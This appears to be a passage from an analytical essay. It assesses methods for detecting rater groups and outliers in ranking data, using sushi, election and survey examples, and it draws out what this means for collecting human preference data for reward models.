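The closest existing method is in Diaconis and Eriksson's *Markov Bases for Noncommutative Fourier Analysis of Ranked Data*, which tests whether rankings contain structure beyond the table of how many raters put each item in each position. In Population 1, for example, the table records that 280 raters put A first and 280 put B second, but not that they are the same people. If the two choices were unrelated, about 84 raters would submit ACBD and another 84 would submit DBCA, but nobody submits either ranking.

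To test real data, Diaconis and Eriksson generate random datasets with exactly the same table. They repeatedly make small exchanges that leave the table unchanged, such as replacing one ABCD and one BADC with one ABDC and one BACD. They then measure how strongly pairs of items occupy pairs of positions together, beyond what the table explains.

Diaconis and Eriksson applied this to 5,738 ballots from an American Psychological Association election with five candidates. The measure was 459 for the real ballots and averaged about 16 over 100 simulated sets, so chance is not a credible explanation. In a German survey, 2,262 people ranked four political goals. The measure was 268 for the real rankings, but the simulated average was 169, so most of a pattern that looks impressive on its own can be compatible with the simpler table. They still considered the excess large enough to investigate. About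 10²⁸ different datasets match the survey's table.

This test can justify looking for groups, but it doesn't test a group that the two-block method has found. Comparing the groups with each other doesn't validate them either. *Beyond Kemeny Medians* (2026) includes a test of whether two samples of rankings come from the same distribution, based on how central each ranking is. That kind of test suits samples defined in advance, such as raters from two countries. The two-block method sorted the raters in Population 2 by their orders, so the two groups have no order in common. Any reasonable test would show that they differ, even if everyone had answered at random.

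### Resampling the raters and changing the items

Another check is to draw 400 raters from the data with replacement, repeat the analysis and see whether the same groups return. Population 1 would pass because almost every resample would contain the same two groups, with their sizes typically varying by about nine raters.

Population 2's second group is much less stable. In the second round, the block of C and D has a sum of 120, while C alone, D alone and the two blocks that leave out only A or only B each have 110. Across resamples, the lead of 10 over each of these blocks varies with a standard deviation of about 11, so C alone would score higher than C and D in roughly one resample in five. The other three blocks are just as close, so many resamples would give a different preferred block.

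However, this works only because the sample is small. With 40,000 raters in the same proportions, the lead would be 1,000 and its standard deviation about 112, so nearly every resample would return the group that prefers C and D. Hennig and Lin explain that resampling can't replace a noise model because the new datasets inherit whatever clusters, real or apparent, were in the original. Resampling shows whether more raters from the same source would change the result. Diaconis and Eriksson used it for this, and the two real datasets gave averages of 469 and 269, close to the original figures.

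Statistical models of groups often report this kind of uncertainty. *MSmix* (2024), a software package that fits mixtures of Mallows models with Spearman distance, gives confidence intervals for each group's size and shared ranking. It also gives the probability that each rater belongs to each group, whereas the two-block method assigns every rater to one group without a probability. In one *MSmix* example, several raters are nearly as likely to belong to one group as to another.

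Researchers can also test such models on artificial data where they know the true groups. *Efficient and accurate inference for mixtures of Mallows models with Spearman distance* (2022) did this with 2,000 simulated raters, 25 items and two to four groups, and recovery worsened as the groups became harder to separate. A similar experiment for the two-block method could include datasets like Population 2, which has no second camp.

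The most direct check is to have the same raters rank a second set of items, such as four answers to a different household question with the same range of lengths as the wine-stain answers. If Population 1's groups reflect a lasting preference for short or long answers, the same 120 people should form the second group again.

Suppose instead that the 240 evenly spread raters in Population 2 choose at random each time. The method would probably again find a second group of about 80, but only about 27 of the original 80 would be in it. That is a third of them, compared with a fifth of all raters, so it could look like weak evidence of a lasting camp. The fractions differ because the steady ABCD raters never join the second group. The right comparison is with the 80 raters in the original noisy group, about 27 of whom would also join the new second group.

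## What the method found in sushi rankings, an election and a survey

Nobody knows the true groups in real rankings, but we can compare a method's groups with raw counts, what random raters would produce, and other analyses of the same data. Choulakian and Allard ran the two-block method on sushi rankings and on ballots from an election. Choulakian had earlier used its predecessor on a German survey.

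### Ten kinds of sushi

The sushi data come from a survey that Kamishima published in 2003, in which 5,000 people across Japan each ranked the same ten kinds. The answers vary so much that no order appears more than three times. Choulakian and Allard found four coherent groups:

| Group | Raters | Preferred block | Crossing index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,418 (48.36%) | Fatty tuna, sea urchin, salmon roe, tuna, sea eel, shrimp | 27% |
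| 2 | 955 (19.10%) | Fatty tuna, sea eel, shrimp, egg, tuna, squid | 35% |
| 3 | 662 (13.24%) | Fatty tuna, salmon roe, tuna, tuna roll | 31% |
| 4 | 347 (6.94%) | Squid, sea urchin, salmon roe, shrimp | 35% |

The other 618 raters (12.36%) form the noisy group. A fifth round found only 38 of them in coherent clusters. (The paper's text gives the third group a crossing index of 27.3% and a taste for sea urchin. Its Borda scale implies 31% and has salmon roe in that place.)

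Groups 1 and 2 share four of their six favourites. For the other two, group 1 likes sea urchin and salmon roe, which Choulakian and Allard call "daring", while group 2 prefers egg and squid. Group 3 puts all three tuna items in its preferred block, while group 4 puts none of them there.

Choulakian and Allard don't give a Borda scale for the whole sample, but we can average the scales of the four groups, weighted by group size. These groups include 88% of the raters.

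| Sushi | Group 1 | Group 2 | Four groups pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatty tuna | 7.62 | 6.15 | 6.94 |
| Tuna | 5.49 | 5.55 | 5.41 |
| Salmon roe | 5.92 | 2.45 | 5.31 |
| Shrimp | 5.04 | 5.92 | 5.00 |
| Sea eel | 5.35 | 5.97 | 4.96 |
| Sea urchin | 6.31 | 1.44 | 4.74 |
| Squid | 3.10 | 5.41 | 3.93 |
| Tuna roll | 3.27 | 3.80 | 3.79 |
| Egg | 1.94 | 5.76 | 3.16 |
| Cucumber roll | 0.97 | 2.56 | 1.76 |

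Sea urchin is second in group 1 and last in group 2, but sixth in the pooled column, with a score close to the midpoint of 4.5. The 618 missing raters can't change that score much. Over the full sample it would be between 4.15 and 5.26 even if they had all ranked sea urchin first or all ranked it last.

Pooling distorts first place less. Fatty tuna is first in the pooled order and in groups 1, 2 and 3, which hold 81% of the sample, so a caterer who could serve only one kind would choose well from the pooled order. Plain tuna, second in the pooled order, would be a worse choice because no group ranks it higher than third and group 4 ranks it last.

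Group 1 is far too large to have come from random answers. If all orders were equally common, about 24 of the 5,000 raters would rank the group's six favourites above the other four items, but 314 did. The group's seven clusters would together hold about 640 raters, a quarter of the actual number.

Group 4 is less convincing. Its four favourites span 0.51 on the Borda scale and its other six items span 0.87, compared with 2.58 and 2.30 in group 1. The evenly spread raters in Population 2 produced a second group with a similarly flat profile. Group 4 isn't purely random, though. Fatty tuna and plain tuna were on the same side of all four splits, so random raters would score them about equally, but group 4 prefers fatty tuna by 0.87.

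### How mixture models find groups

Most statisticians look for groups in rankings with a mixture model. It assumes that the population contains a fixed number of groups, each with its own typical ranking, and that members depart from it at random. In a Mallows mixture, a group has a central ranking ρ and a concentration α, and the chance that a member submits ranking R is

$$P(R) = \frac{1}{Z(\alpha)}\exp\left(-\frac{\alpha}{d}\,D(R,\rho)\right)$$

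where d is the number of items, D is a distance between rankings and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. A large α means that members stay close to the centre.

Vitelli, Sørensen and colleagues (2014), in *Probabilistic preference learning with the Mallows rank model*, fitted such a mixture to the sushi rankings. Their distance, the footrule, adds up how many places each item has moved. Each round of fitting has two steps. The computer first calculates each rater's chance of belonging to each current group, which is proportional to the group's size times P(R), and assigns the rater at random with those chances. It then uses the assignments to update the groups' sizes, centres and concentrations. After a million rounds, the share of rounds that a rater spent in each group measures how certain the assignment is.

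Plackett–Luce mixtures replace the central ranking with a score for each item. A rater picks a first choice with probability proportional to the exponential of its score, then picks each later choice from the remaining items in the same way. With two items, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

The analyst still has to choose the number of groups, usually by trying several and looking for an "elbow", the point after which adding another group only slightly reduces the total distance between raters and their group centres. Vitelli and colleagues chose six groups for the sushi data. *BayesMallows* (2019), which describes a software package for these models, chose five and said the choice was not "clear-cut". It also traced some differences from the earlier results to a bug in the code that sampled group sizes.

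Both mixtures support much of what the two-block method found. One of the six clusters matches group 1's order except that two pairs of neighbours are swapped. Another begins with fatty tuna, salmon roe, tuna and tuna roll, group 3's four favourites in the same order. Sea urchin comes last in three of the six clusters, with a combined share of 36.9%, and in groups 2 and 3 of the two-block analysis, which together hold 32.3%. In the five-cluster version, sea urchin comes second in two clusters and last in the other three. Vitelli and colleagues could also match their clusters to those in Lu and Boutilier (2014), *Effective Sampling and Learning for Mallows Models with Pairwise-Preference Data*.

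The group sizes agree less well. In Vitelli and colleagues' table, the cluster that resembles group 1 has 24.3% of the raters. Choulakian and Allard give that cluster's share as 27.56% and contrast it with 48.36% for their own group. The larger figure isn't necessarily better, because the two-block method only requires raters in a group to roughly agree on which six items are best, while Mallows clustering also penalises differences in how they order those six.

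### The psychologists' election

In 1980 the American Psychological Association elected a president from five candidates. Candidates A and C were research psychologists, D and E were clinicians, and B was a community psychologist. Of the 15,449 ballots cast, Choulakian and Allard analysed the 5,738 complete ones, the same set that Diaconis and Eriksson analysed.

| Group | Share | A | B | C | D | E |
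|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 31.0% | 3.15 | 1.31 | 3.55 | 0.85 | 1.15 |
| Clinical | 23.7% | 1.28 | 1.28 | 0.83 | 3.30 | 3.31 |
| Third | 14.2% | 2.70 | 2.96 | 0.66 | 2.97 | 0.71 |
| Fourth | 12.0% | 0.77 | 2.86 | 2.85 | 0.72 | 2.80 |

The remaining 19.1% are in the noisy group. Choulakian and Allard consider only the first two groups meaningful, and the raw counts support this view. If all 120 orders were equally common, any given pair of candidates would be the top two on about 574 ballots. A and C were the top two on 1,233 ballots, and D and E on 834.

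By contrast, the preferences typical of the third and fourth groups were less common than random voting would produce. Most members of the third group put C and E in the last two places, which happened on 512 ballots, compared with about 574 expected from random voting. Most of the fourth group put A and D last, which happened on 350 ballots. These groups are large only because the method had already removed the voters with more common preferences. Their crossing indices, 12.45% and 10.22%, don't show this, since they are about as low as those of the research and clinical groups.

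Persi Diaconis had found the same two camps in 1989 without sorting voters into groups. He used a spectral analysis, which breaks the ballot counts into independent parts like those Crisman and Orrison describe. One part is the pattern of paired positions that Diaconis and Eriksson later tested. Diaconis concluded that voters first choose between the academics and the clinicians, then choose within that pair, with B in the middle and perhaps closer to the clinicians. The two methods are quite different, so their agreement is good evidence for the camps in these ballots.

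A mixture that Murphy and Martin published in 2003 looks nothing like this. It measures distance by the smallest number of swaps, between any two candidates, that turns one ranking into another. Their preferred version has five groups:

| Share | Central ranking |
|---|---|
| 42% | D, B, E, C, A |
| 31% | C, D, E, A, B |
| 12% | B, C, A, D, E |
| 8% | B, C, A, E, D |
| 7% | B, D, A, E, C |

None of these rankings begins with both researchers or both clinicians. Murphy and Martin chose the number of groups with a statistical criterion that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. Under a second criterion, which also penalises overlapping groups, the best model had one group for the entire electorate, centred on B, C, A, E, D. The mixture therefore obscured the main division between voters, but it did find small groups, since three of its five are no bigger than the smallest group that Choulakian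 and Allard named.

### Four political goals

The German survey, which had 2,262 respondents, is the one that Diaconis and Eriksson tested. Respondents ranked four goals: maintaining order (A), giving people more say in government decisions (B), fighting rising prices (C) and protecting freedom of speech (D). The political scientist Ronald Inglehart had argued that Europeans who lived through the wars valued order and material security, while some of the young cared more about democracy and liberty. He classified people as materialists if their top two choices were A and C, postmaterialists if they were B and D, and mixed otherwise.

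Choulakian also found three groups and gave them the same names. They hold 70.95%, 20.07% and 7.65% of the sample, plus 1.33% outliers, all of whom submitted the order DACB. Choulakian concluded that this validates Inglehart's theory. But Inglehart's own rule gives 52.52% materialists, 7.65% postmaterialists and 39.83% mixed. The published counts for the 24 orders show where each person went:

| Inglehart's type | Choulakian's materialists | Choulakian's postmaterialists | Choulakian's mixed group | Outliers |
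|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Materialist** | 1,188 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Postmaterialist** | 0 | 173 | 0 | 0 |
| **Mixed** | 417 | 281 | 173 | 30 |

Only 173 of Inglehart's 901 mixed respondents are in Choulakian's mixed group. (Inglehart's rule also happens to classify 173 people as postmaterialists.) Most of Choulakian's postmaterialists are mixed by Inglehart's definition. The split that defines this group puts B, C and D above A, so its members share a low ranking for order. They rate fighting inflation, a materialist goal, about as highly as free speech, with Borda scores of 1.71 and 1.77.

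The mixed group also disappeared when Choulakian repeated the analysis using only the top two choices, as Inglehart had, and treating the others as tied. That analysis found only materialists and postmaterialists.

The groups also change under Choulakian and Allard's later version of the method, which tests each cluster separately. Applying its rules by hand to the 24 counts gives the same first group of 1,605 people, but the second shrinks from 454 to 296, all of whom put order last. The third has 246 people who lean towards A and B, and the last 115 all put free speech first. The second split is also fragile. The block of B, C and D has a sum of 523, only 12 more than the 511 for B and C alone. That lead has a sampling standard deviation of about 21, so another survey of the same population could easily produce a different second group.

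The counts themselves give better evidence for a small postmaterialist camp. Four pairs set a materialist goal against a postmaterialist one. The materialist goal came first in all four pairs for 1,188 respondents, in three for 417, in only one for 126 and in none for 173. If everyone shared the materialist order and made mistakes, fewer people should reverse all four pairs than reverse three. Instead, 173 reversed all four and 126 reversed three, which suggests that some people do hold the opposite view. This supports one of Inglehart's three types, but it is little evidence on whether the mixed respondents are a group.

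### Do mixture models hide small groups?

Choulakian says that two earlier mixture models had "masked" the mixed group in this survey. Both models have two materialist groups, one that puts prices first and one that puts order first, and a postmaterialist group. The groups' shares are 44.9%, 32.6% and 22.5% in Marcel Croon's 1989 Plackett–Luce-type model, and 35.2%, 44.1% and 20.8% in Lee and Yu's 2012 model, which uses a weighted footrule distance. Lee and Yu concluded that Inglehart's theory did not suit Germany.

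Croon's published scores let us check the charge. In the postmaterialist group they are 0.630 for B, 0.071 for D, −0.010 for C and −0.691 for A. A member therefore puts B first with probability 42%, D with 24%, C with 22% and A with 11%. After choosing B, the member puts D second with probability 42%. Working through the top two choices in all three groups and weighting by group size gives the following:

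| Top two choices | Croon's mixture implies | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| A and C (materialist) | 52.7% | 52.5% |
| B and D (postmaterialist) | 7.3% | 7.6% |
| Any other pair (mixed) | 40.0% | 39.8% |

The mixture accounts for Inglehart's mixed respondents almost exactly without giving them a group, by treating them as members of the other groups whose choices varied. The same calculation for the five orders in Choulakian's own mixed group predicts about 184 people, and the survey had 173. If there were a hidden group, the survey should have more people than the model predicts, and it doesn't. Croon fitted the scores to the same data, so this check doesn't prove that the model is right, but it counts against the claim that the model missed something.

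Choulakian and Allard give two general reasons why mixtures might hide small groups. The first is that models like Plackett–Luce reduce a ranking to comparisons between pairs. That describes the reward-model pipeline better than it does a Plackett–Luce mixture, which assigns a probability to each rater's complete ranking and so keeps that rater's choices together. The second is that the distance between two rankings has a fixed maximum, so an unusual rater is never very far from a group's centre. That is true, but the two-block scores are also bounded.

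A more practical way for a mixture to absorb unusual raters is to put them in a loose cluster. Every ranking has some chance of coming from every cluster, but distant rankings are much more likely under a loose cluster than a tight one. In the six-cluster sushi model, a ranking at a footrule distance of 20 from the centre is 2.4% as likely as the central ranking in the loosest cluster and 0.013% as likely in the tightest. The loosest cluster is also the largest, at 27.8%. Some of its members may have little in common except that they fit the other clusters worse.

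The elbow rule can also miss small groups, because separating a few per cent of the raters barely changes the total distance. Vitelli and colleagues also chose a setting that favours clusters of equal size. With six clusters, it works like adding 833 imaginary raters to each. If the code followed the stated formula, a cluster with 347 real members, the size of group 4, should have a reported share of about 12% instead of 7%. The smallest reported share is 10.7%.

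Group 4 is the best candidate for a sushi group that the mixtures masked. None of the six clusters, and none of the five in *BayesMallows*, combines a liking for sea urchin with a dislike of tuna. The default setting in *BayesMallows* adds only ten imaginary raters per cluster. But group 4 also has the flattest profile of the groups, and its existence still needs to be proved.

These problems with mixtures are avoidable. *Efficiently Learning Mixtures of Mallows Models* (Liu and Moitra, 2018) gave the first efficient algorithm that provably recovers a Mallows mixture with any fixed number of groups. The guarantee requires enough data and raters whose rankings follow such a mixture.

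### Tests on new data

The fairest way to compare the methods would be to withhold some of each rater's choices and test which method predicts them best. Mixture researchers have done this for their own models. Vitelli and colleagues withheld one comparison from each of 6,004 people who had rated films. With five clusters, the model gave the correct answer a median probability of 0.82, compared with 0.80 for eleven clusters. In a simulation with three true groups, the model predicted 75% of missing comparisons correctly when it assumed one group, 79.1% with three and 79% with five. Accounting for groups therefore improved prediction slightly, but accuracy was almost the same with too many groups as with the right number.

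*On A Mallows-type Model For (Ranked) Choices* (2022) used the sushi rankings for a similar comparison of Mallows, Plackett–Luce and a new model, with separate training and test data. It didn't include the two-block method. That method can't be scored on the usual measure because it doesn't assign probabilities to rankings, but a group's Borda order could still be used to predict a member's hidden choices.

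Another option is to compare the groups with facts about the raters that the analysis didn't use. Eliseussen, Frigessi and Vitelli (2023), in *Rank-based Bayesian clustering via covariate-informed Mallows mixtures*, plotted respondents' recorded characteristics for each of six sushi clusters. Choulakian and Allard made no such comparison, though the sushi data include the respondents' regions. They come closest with the election, where the candidates' professions help explain the first two groups.

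Thirty-nine psychologists at the University of Nijmegen ranked nine areas of their department in 1968. Choulakian's earlier method divided them into 23 who preferred quantitative areas and 16 who preferred qualitative ones. Jan de Leeuw, using a form of principal component analysis, had already reported a fairly clear distinction between the two kinds of area.

A brief search in December 2026 found no replication of the two-block method by other researchers and no test of its groups on held-out data. Other methods have found the same main divisions, over sea urchin and between researchers and clinicians. But no outside analysis has confirmed the smaller groups, which the two-block method is supposed to be better at finding.

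## Telling outliers from small minorities and careless raters

Raters who fit no group are as hard to interpret as the smaller groups. Calling them outliers doesn't show whether they were careless or just in the minority.

### Two routes to the label

In the 2016 version of the method, a negative score places a rater opposite the group that defines the split. Choulakian treats such raters as outliers if there are few of them and as another group if there are many. In the later version, the outliers are the members of the last, small groups, which Choulakian and Allard merge into the noisy group.

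The German survey shows that rarity alone doesn't make a ranking an outlier. After Choulakian set aside the materialists and postmaterialists, 203 people remained, with six different orders among them. The best split for this group puts maintaining order (A) and a say in government (B) above prices (C) and free speech (D).

| Order | Raters | Rater score |
|---|---|---|
| ADBC | 52 | 0.33 |
| BACD | 48 | 0.67 |
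| DACB | 30 | −0.33 |
| ABDC | 29 | 0.67 |
| BADC | 23 | 0.67 |
| DABC | 21 | 0 |

DABC and DACB differ only in their last two places, but DABC has a score of zero and DACB has a negative score. The rule removes only orders with negative scores, so DABC stayed in the mixed group and DACB became the outlier. Choulakian justified the label by DACB's small share of the sample, 1.33%, but five of the survey's 24 orders were rarer and none of them was labeled an outlier.

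The direction is not very secure, because the block of A and B has a sum of 252, only 17 more than the block of A and D, and that lead has a sampling standard deviation of about 24. If another survey of the same population had left the same six orders, A and D would have come out ahead about one time in four. The DACB raters would then have had the highest possible score, and the 48 BACD raters would have been the ones pointing the wrong way. Under the later rules, the DACB raters belong to the coherent group that puts free speech first.

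When small late groups become outliers, the number of outliers depends on where the analyst stops. This table gives the share of raters left over after each round:

| Groups extracted | Sushi | Psychologists' election |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.6% | 69.0% |
| 2 | 32.5% | 45.3% |
| 3 | 19.3% | 31.1% |
| 4 | 12.4% | 19.1% |
| 5 | 11.6% | 10.5% |

Choulakian and Allard stopped after four groups in both cases. That is a natural stopping point for the sushi data, because a fifth group would have removed hardly anyone. In the election data, a fifth group would have nearly halved the number of voters left over. Choulakian and Allard could interpret only the first two election groups, so they might as easily have stopped there and reported 45.3% outliers instead of 19.1%.

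The election's fifth group was labelled "outlier" even though it has the lowest crossing index of the five, 9.88%. Its members favour candidates A and E, a researcher and a clinician. The low index is poor evidence of a real subgroup, because only about 350 ballots in the group ranked those two highest, compared with the 574 expected from random voting. But an uncommon combination isn't evidence of carelessness either, since some psychologists may have liked both candidates.

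### Four explanations for an unusual ranking

The odd rater in the wine-stain example ranked the long answer first, the single line second, the essay third and the short answer last. This may be a real minority view, held by someone who wants either full instructions or one line and finds the short answer neither complete nor brief enough. The rater may instead have ranked the answers without reading them. Or the rater may have interpreted the instructions differently, taking "best" to mean least likely to ruin the carpet while everyone else judged how easy the answers were to follow.

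The seventh rater's ranking could also be a strategic attempt to help the long answer. The other six raters give the short answer a total Borda score of 10 and the long answer 8. If the seventh had ranked long, single line, short, essay, both would have scored 11. Ranking the short answer last instead leaves it on 10, so the long answer wins by a point. Choulakian compares a few outliers to this kind of manipulation by a small share of voters, and cites the mathematician Donald Saari's result that Borda is the least vulnerable to it of all the methods that award points by rank.

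More evidence could separate the four explanations. In the ideal case, the rater would respond to three changes as follows:

| Explanation | Ranks the same items again later | Gets clearer instructions | Learns that the answers won't affect the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority view | Same order | Same order | Same order |
| Carelessness | Different order | Different order | Different order |
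| Different reading | Same order | Moves towards the others | Same order |
| Strategic answering | Same order | Same order | Rival moves up |

A rater who ranks four items at random has a one in 24 chance of giving the same ranking when shown them again, and on average will agree with the earlier ranking on half the pairs. The items have to appear in a new order each time, because otherwise a careless rater who always leaves them as displayed would look perfectly consistent.

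Repeating questions won't reveal that a rater has read the instructions differently because, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every consistency check. They suggest interviewing raters about how they interpreted the criteria, or using differential item functioning analysis to look for questions that groups of raters answer differently because they understand them differently. Clarifying the instructions is a less certain test than the table suggests, because it may also lead someone with a real minority view to give the expected answer.

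### How steady ordinary raters are

An unusual ranking is weaker evidence of an unusual view if ordinary raters often change their minds. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the ten participants who judged the same pairs twice preferred the same response only 68.0% of the time.

At least two very different situations would produce that figure. Perhaps 36% of the judgments were fixed and the rest were coin flips, which match half the time. Or perhaps every judgment leaned 80 to 20 towards one response, in which case two answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. An 80–20 lean contains a good deal of information about preferences, while coin flips contain none. A third round of judgments wouldn't distinguish the two situations, because all three answers would agree 52% of the time in both. A fourth round could, but only with a lot of data, because the rates of complete agreement would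 be 44% and 41%.

Unsteadiness of this size can create outliers even when all the raters agree. Suppose they share the order ABCD but put neighbouring items in the right order only 80% of the time, following a Mallows model based on Kendall distance. On the split between A and B and C and D, about 9% would score zero and another 1.4% would have negative scores, slightly more than the share of DACB raters in the German survey.

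Ghafouri and colleagues checked two datasets for inconsistent raters, counting a rater as inconsistent on a pair of very similar items if their two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, where people score chatbot responses, 136 of 683 pairs (about 20%) had such a gap, though the rate was 55% in a broader count of about 44,000 pairs in the appendix. In PluriHarms, where 100 people scored prompts for harmfulness, 240 of 673 pairs (about 36%) did. One PluriHarms rater scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version of the same request at 0.

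In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt, response and model were identical. The researchers attributed 25 of these to people having no real preference, 14 to preferences made up on the spot, four to confusion or inattention, and one to a real but unsettled view. One person scored an ordinary reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The labels depend on the researchers' opinion of what people could plausibly care about, and the researchers put all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, in the no-preference category. They also selected the cases for being inconsistent, so the proportions don't describe raters in general.

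To measure each rater's inconsistency, they sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy, and calculated

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within a theme}}{\text{expected variance of as many of the rater's scores picked at random}}$$

A ratio well below 1 means the rater gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme. A ratio near 1 suggests that the rater's preferences are weak or absent.

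A ratio near 1 may not mean that a rater was careless. Suppose a rater always gives 90 to prompts asking how to cause harm and 10 to prompts asking how to prevent it. If every theme contains equal numbers of both kinds, this rater's scores vary as much within a theme as they do overall. The ratio is then about 1, the same as for someone answering at random, even though the rater consistently follows a clear rule.

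This matters for their finding that filtering out inconsistent raters changes the verdict on many prompts. Raters with high ratios gave lower harm scores on average, with a correlation of −0.65. They may be careless, or they may draw finer distinctions within each theme. In simulated panels of five, the majority verdict changed for 17 prompts when only raters from the half with lower ratios voted, and for 11 when only raters from the other half did. These changes don't show which half is right.

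The ratios also varied smoothly across raters, with no gap between good and bad ones, so an analyst who wants to remove unreliable raters has to choose an arbitrary cutoff, much as with the size of the noisy group. Demographic and psychological traits barely predicted the ratios.

Repeated questions are a more direct test. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. Twenty repeats per person are enough to estimate the consistency of a whole workforce but too few to judge individuals. If developers kept everyone who matched more than 10 of their 20 earlier choices, 41% of raters who answered by coin flip would pass, and about 7% of raters who truly repeat their choices 68% of the time would fail.

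### Coherent groups that come from shared conditions

The opposite mistake is to assume that raters who agree with one another must share distinct values. Suppose 200 of 1,000 raters work for a vendor that sets tight quotas, and they prefer short responses because those are quicker to check. They could form a coherent group with a crossing index of 0% and pass repeated-question tests for as long as the quotas lasted. They would also score highly in quality control based on agreement.

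In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose an audit for a related problem. They hypothesize that prolonged stress changes what raters reward, for example by making them prefer responses that offer immediate emotional validation. The stress might come from other work, such as labelling violent content for the same vendor, or from distressing prompts in the comparisons themselves.

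If a fraction f of judgments come from raters in such a state, and the state raises the chance of choosing a certain kind of response by δ, that kind's share of pairwise choices rises by fδ. If f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, the share rises by 3 points, enough to turn a 49% minority into a 52% majority. Collecting more judgments under the same conditions doesn't remove this shift.

Shared conditions also make a dataset less informative than its size suggests. If N raters work in equal clusters of n, the number of independent raters they are worth is

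$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

where ρ measures how much more alike answers are within a cluster than between clusters. It is 0 if raters in the same cluster are no more alike than anyone else and 1 if they all answer identically. With 1,000 raters in clusters of 200 and a ρ of 0.1, the formula gives about 48.

Hiring more people at the same five workplaces would hardly help, because the effective number of raters cannot exceed 5/0.1 = 50. If a group contained 20% of the raters, the usual margin of error for its size would be about 2.5 percentage points with 1,000 independent raters and about 11 points with 48. A small group could easily appear or disappear depending on which vendors a developer hired.

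These values are illustrative, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that nobody has directly measured ρ among feedback raters. The public evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, so the size of any effect on preference data is unknown. A high ρ wouldn't prove that working conditions caused it, since vendors often recruit in one region and their raters may share a culture.

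Timing could help separate these causes. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect state effects to grow during a session, to concentrate on certain topics, and to appear in many raters at once after a change in policy or workload. If labels stayed stable after controlling for topic, model version and changes to the instructions, they would count that as evidence against their hypothesis. Moving raters between workplaces would be a stronger test, because raters should keep their lasting views after the move but not the effects of their old working conditions.

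### Deleting a minority or keeping noise

Suppose 480 of 900 raters (53.3%) prefer response X to response Y, and a developer is unsure whether to keep another 100. If those 100 are answering at random, keeping them lowers X's share to about 53.0%, and X still wins. If all 100 sincerely prefer Y, X's true share is 48%, and deleting them makes the wrong response win.

Random noise mostly reduces precision. If every member of the sushi survey's noisy group had answered at random, a close comparison would have needed about 14% more raters to make up for keeping them. Needing those extra raters is a modest drawback compared with silencing up to an eighth of the sample. Deleting the group is also a poor way to clean up the rankings, because evenly spread random raters can end up in the coherent groups too.

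Keeping every rater is less attractive when the errors lean in one direction. Raters who always choose the response on the left will favour whichever one appears there more often, but developers can fix that by randomising the positions. The lean that Ghafouri and colleagues found in harm ratings is harder to correct. They suggest giving unreliable raters less weight instead of deleting them, but leave open whether either approach produces a better reward model. If the measure of reliability is related to people's opinions, as their inconsistency ratio is, lowering the weights still reduces a minority's influence, though by less than deletion would.

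It is safer to remove raters only on evidence that doesn't depend on which response they preferred, such as failed attention checks or impossibly fast answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* excluded 151 of its 972 main judgments because of incomplete response pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. The first two reasons are easy to defend, but "abnormal behaviour" could come to include an unusual preference unless researchers define it before they see the answers.

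## What feedback data must record, and which datasets record it

We need more than one answer from the same person, both to tell a minority view from carelessness and to use the two-block method. Several theorems show that anonymous comparisons reveal little about the people who made them.

### What anonymous choices leave open

Saravanan and colleagues describe three populations of raters that would each choose response X over response Y half the time. In the first, half the raters always prefer X and half always prefer Y. In the second, every rater leans towards X on some days and Y on others. In the third, nobody prefers either response, but the form doesn't allow ties, so people pick one at random.

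Their model has three quantities for each question. The first, μ, is the fraction of preferences for X minus the fraction for Y. The second, α, is the fraction of answers that would be ties or abstentions if the form allowed them. The third is the persistent disagreement, τ, which is the variance of the raters' personal averages when a choice of X counts as 1 and a choice of Y as −1. Anonymous forced choices reveal μ. However many choices there are, α and τ can still take any values from zero upwards that satisfy

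$$\alpha \le 1-|\mu| \quad\text{and}\quad \tau \le 1-\alpha-\mu^2$$

If 70% of raters choose X, then μ is 0.4 and τ could be anything from 0 to 0.84. This assumes that people without a preference are equally likely to choose either response. If they favoured the response on the left, for example, we couldn't work out μ from the data either.

An abstain button would reveal α, though people abstain for different reasons. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) distinguishes between raters who feel torn about a question they find important and raters who find it trivial. A forced choice makes both look like raters with a clear preference.

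Asking the same people twice reveals τ. If D(different) is the chance that two different raters disagree on a question, and D(same) is the chance that one rater gives different answers on two occasions, then

$$D(\text{different}) - D(\text{same}) = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

To see why, let p be a rater's chance of choosing X. One rater's two answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p), while two raters drawn at random differ with probability 2m(1 − m), where m is the average of p. Averaged over raters, the second probability exceeds the first by twice the variance of p. τ is four times that variance because choices are scored as 1 and −1, so the gap is τ/2.

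Suppose half the raters choose X 90% of the time and the other half choose it 10% of the time. Two different raters then disagree 50% of the time and a single rater's two answers differ 18% of the time, so τ is 2 × (0.50 − 0.18) = 0.64. With 100 raters each answering twice, the standard error of this estimate would be about 0.08.

The identity assumes that preferences stay the same between the two occasions and that the second answer doesn't depend on the first. A rater who remembers the first answer and repeats it makes noise look like persistent disagreement. Both disagreement rates also have to come from the same questions. For example, combining the figures for OpenAI's contractors and the three-day retest gives τ = −0.09, but a variance can't be negative.

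Even a perfect estimate of τ doesn't show whether the raters form camps. If 32% of raters always choose X, 32% always choose Y and 36% toss a coin, the two disagreement rates are again 50% and 18%.

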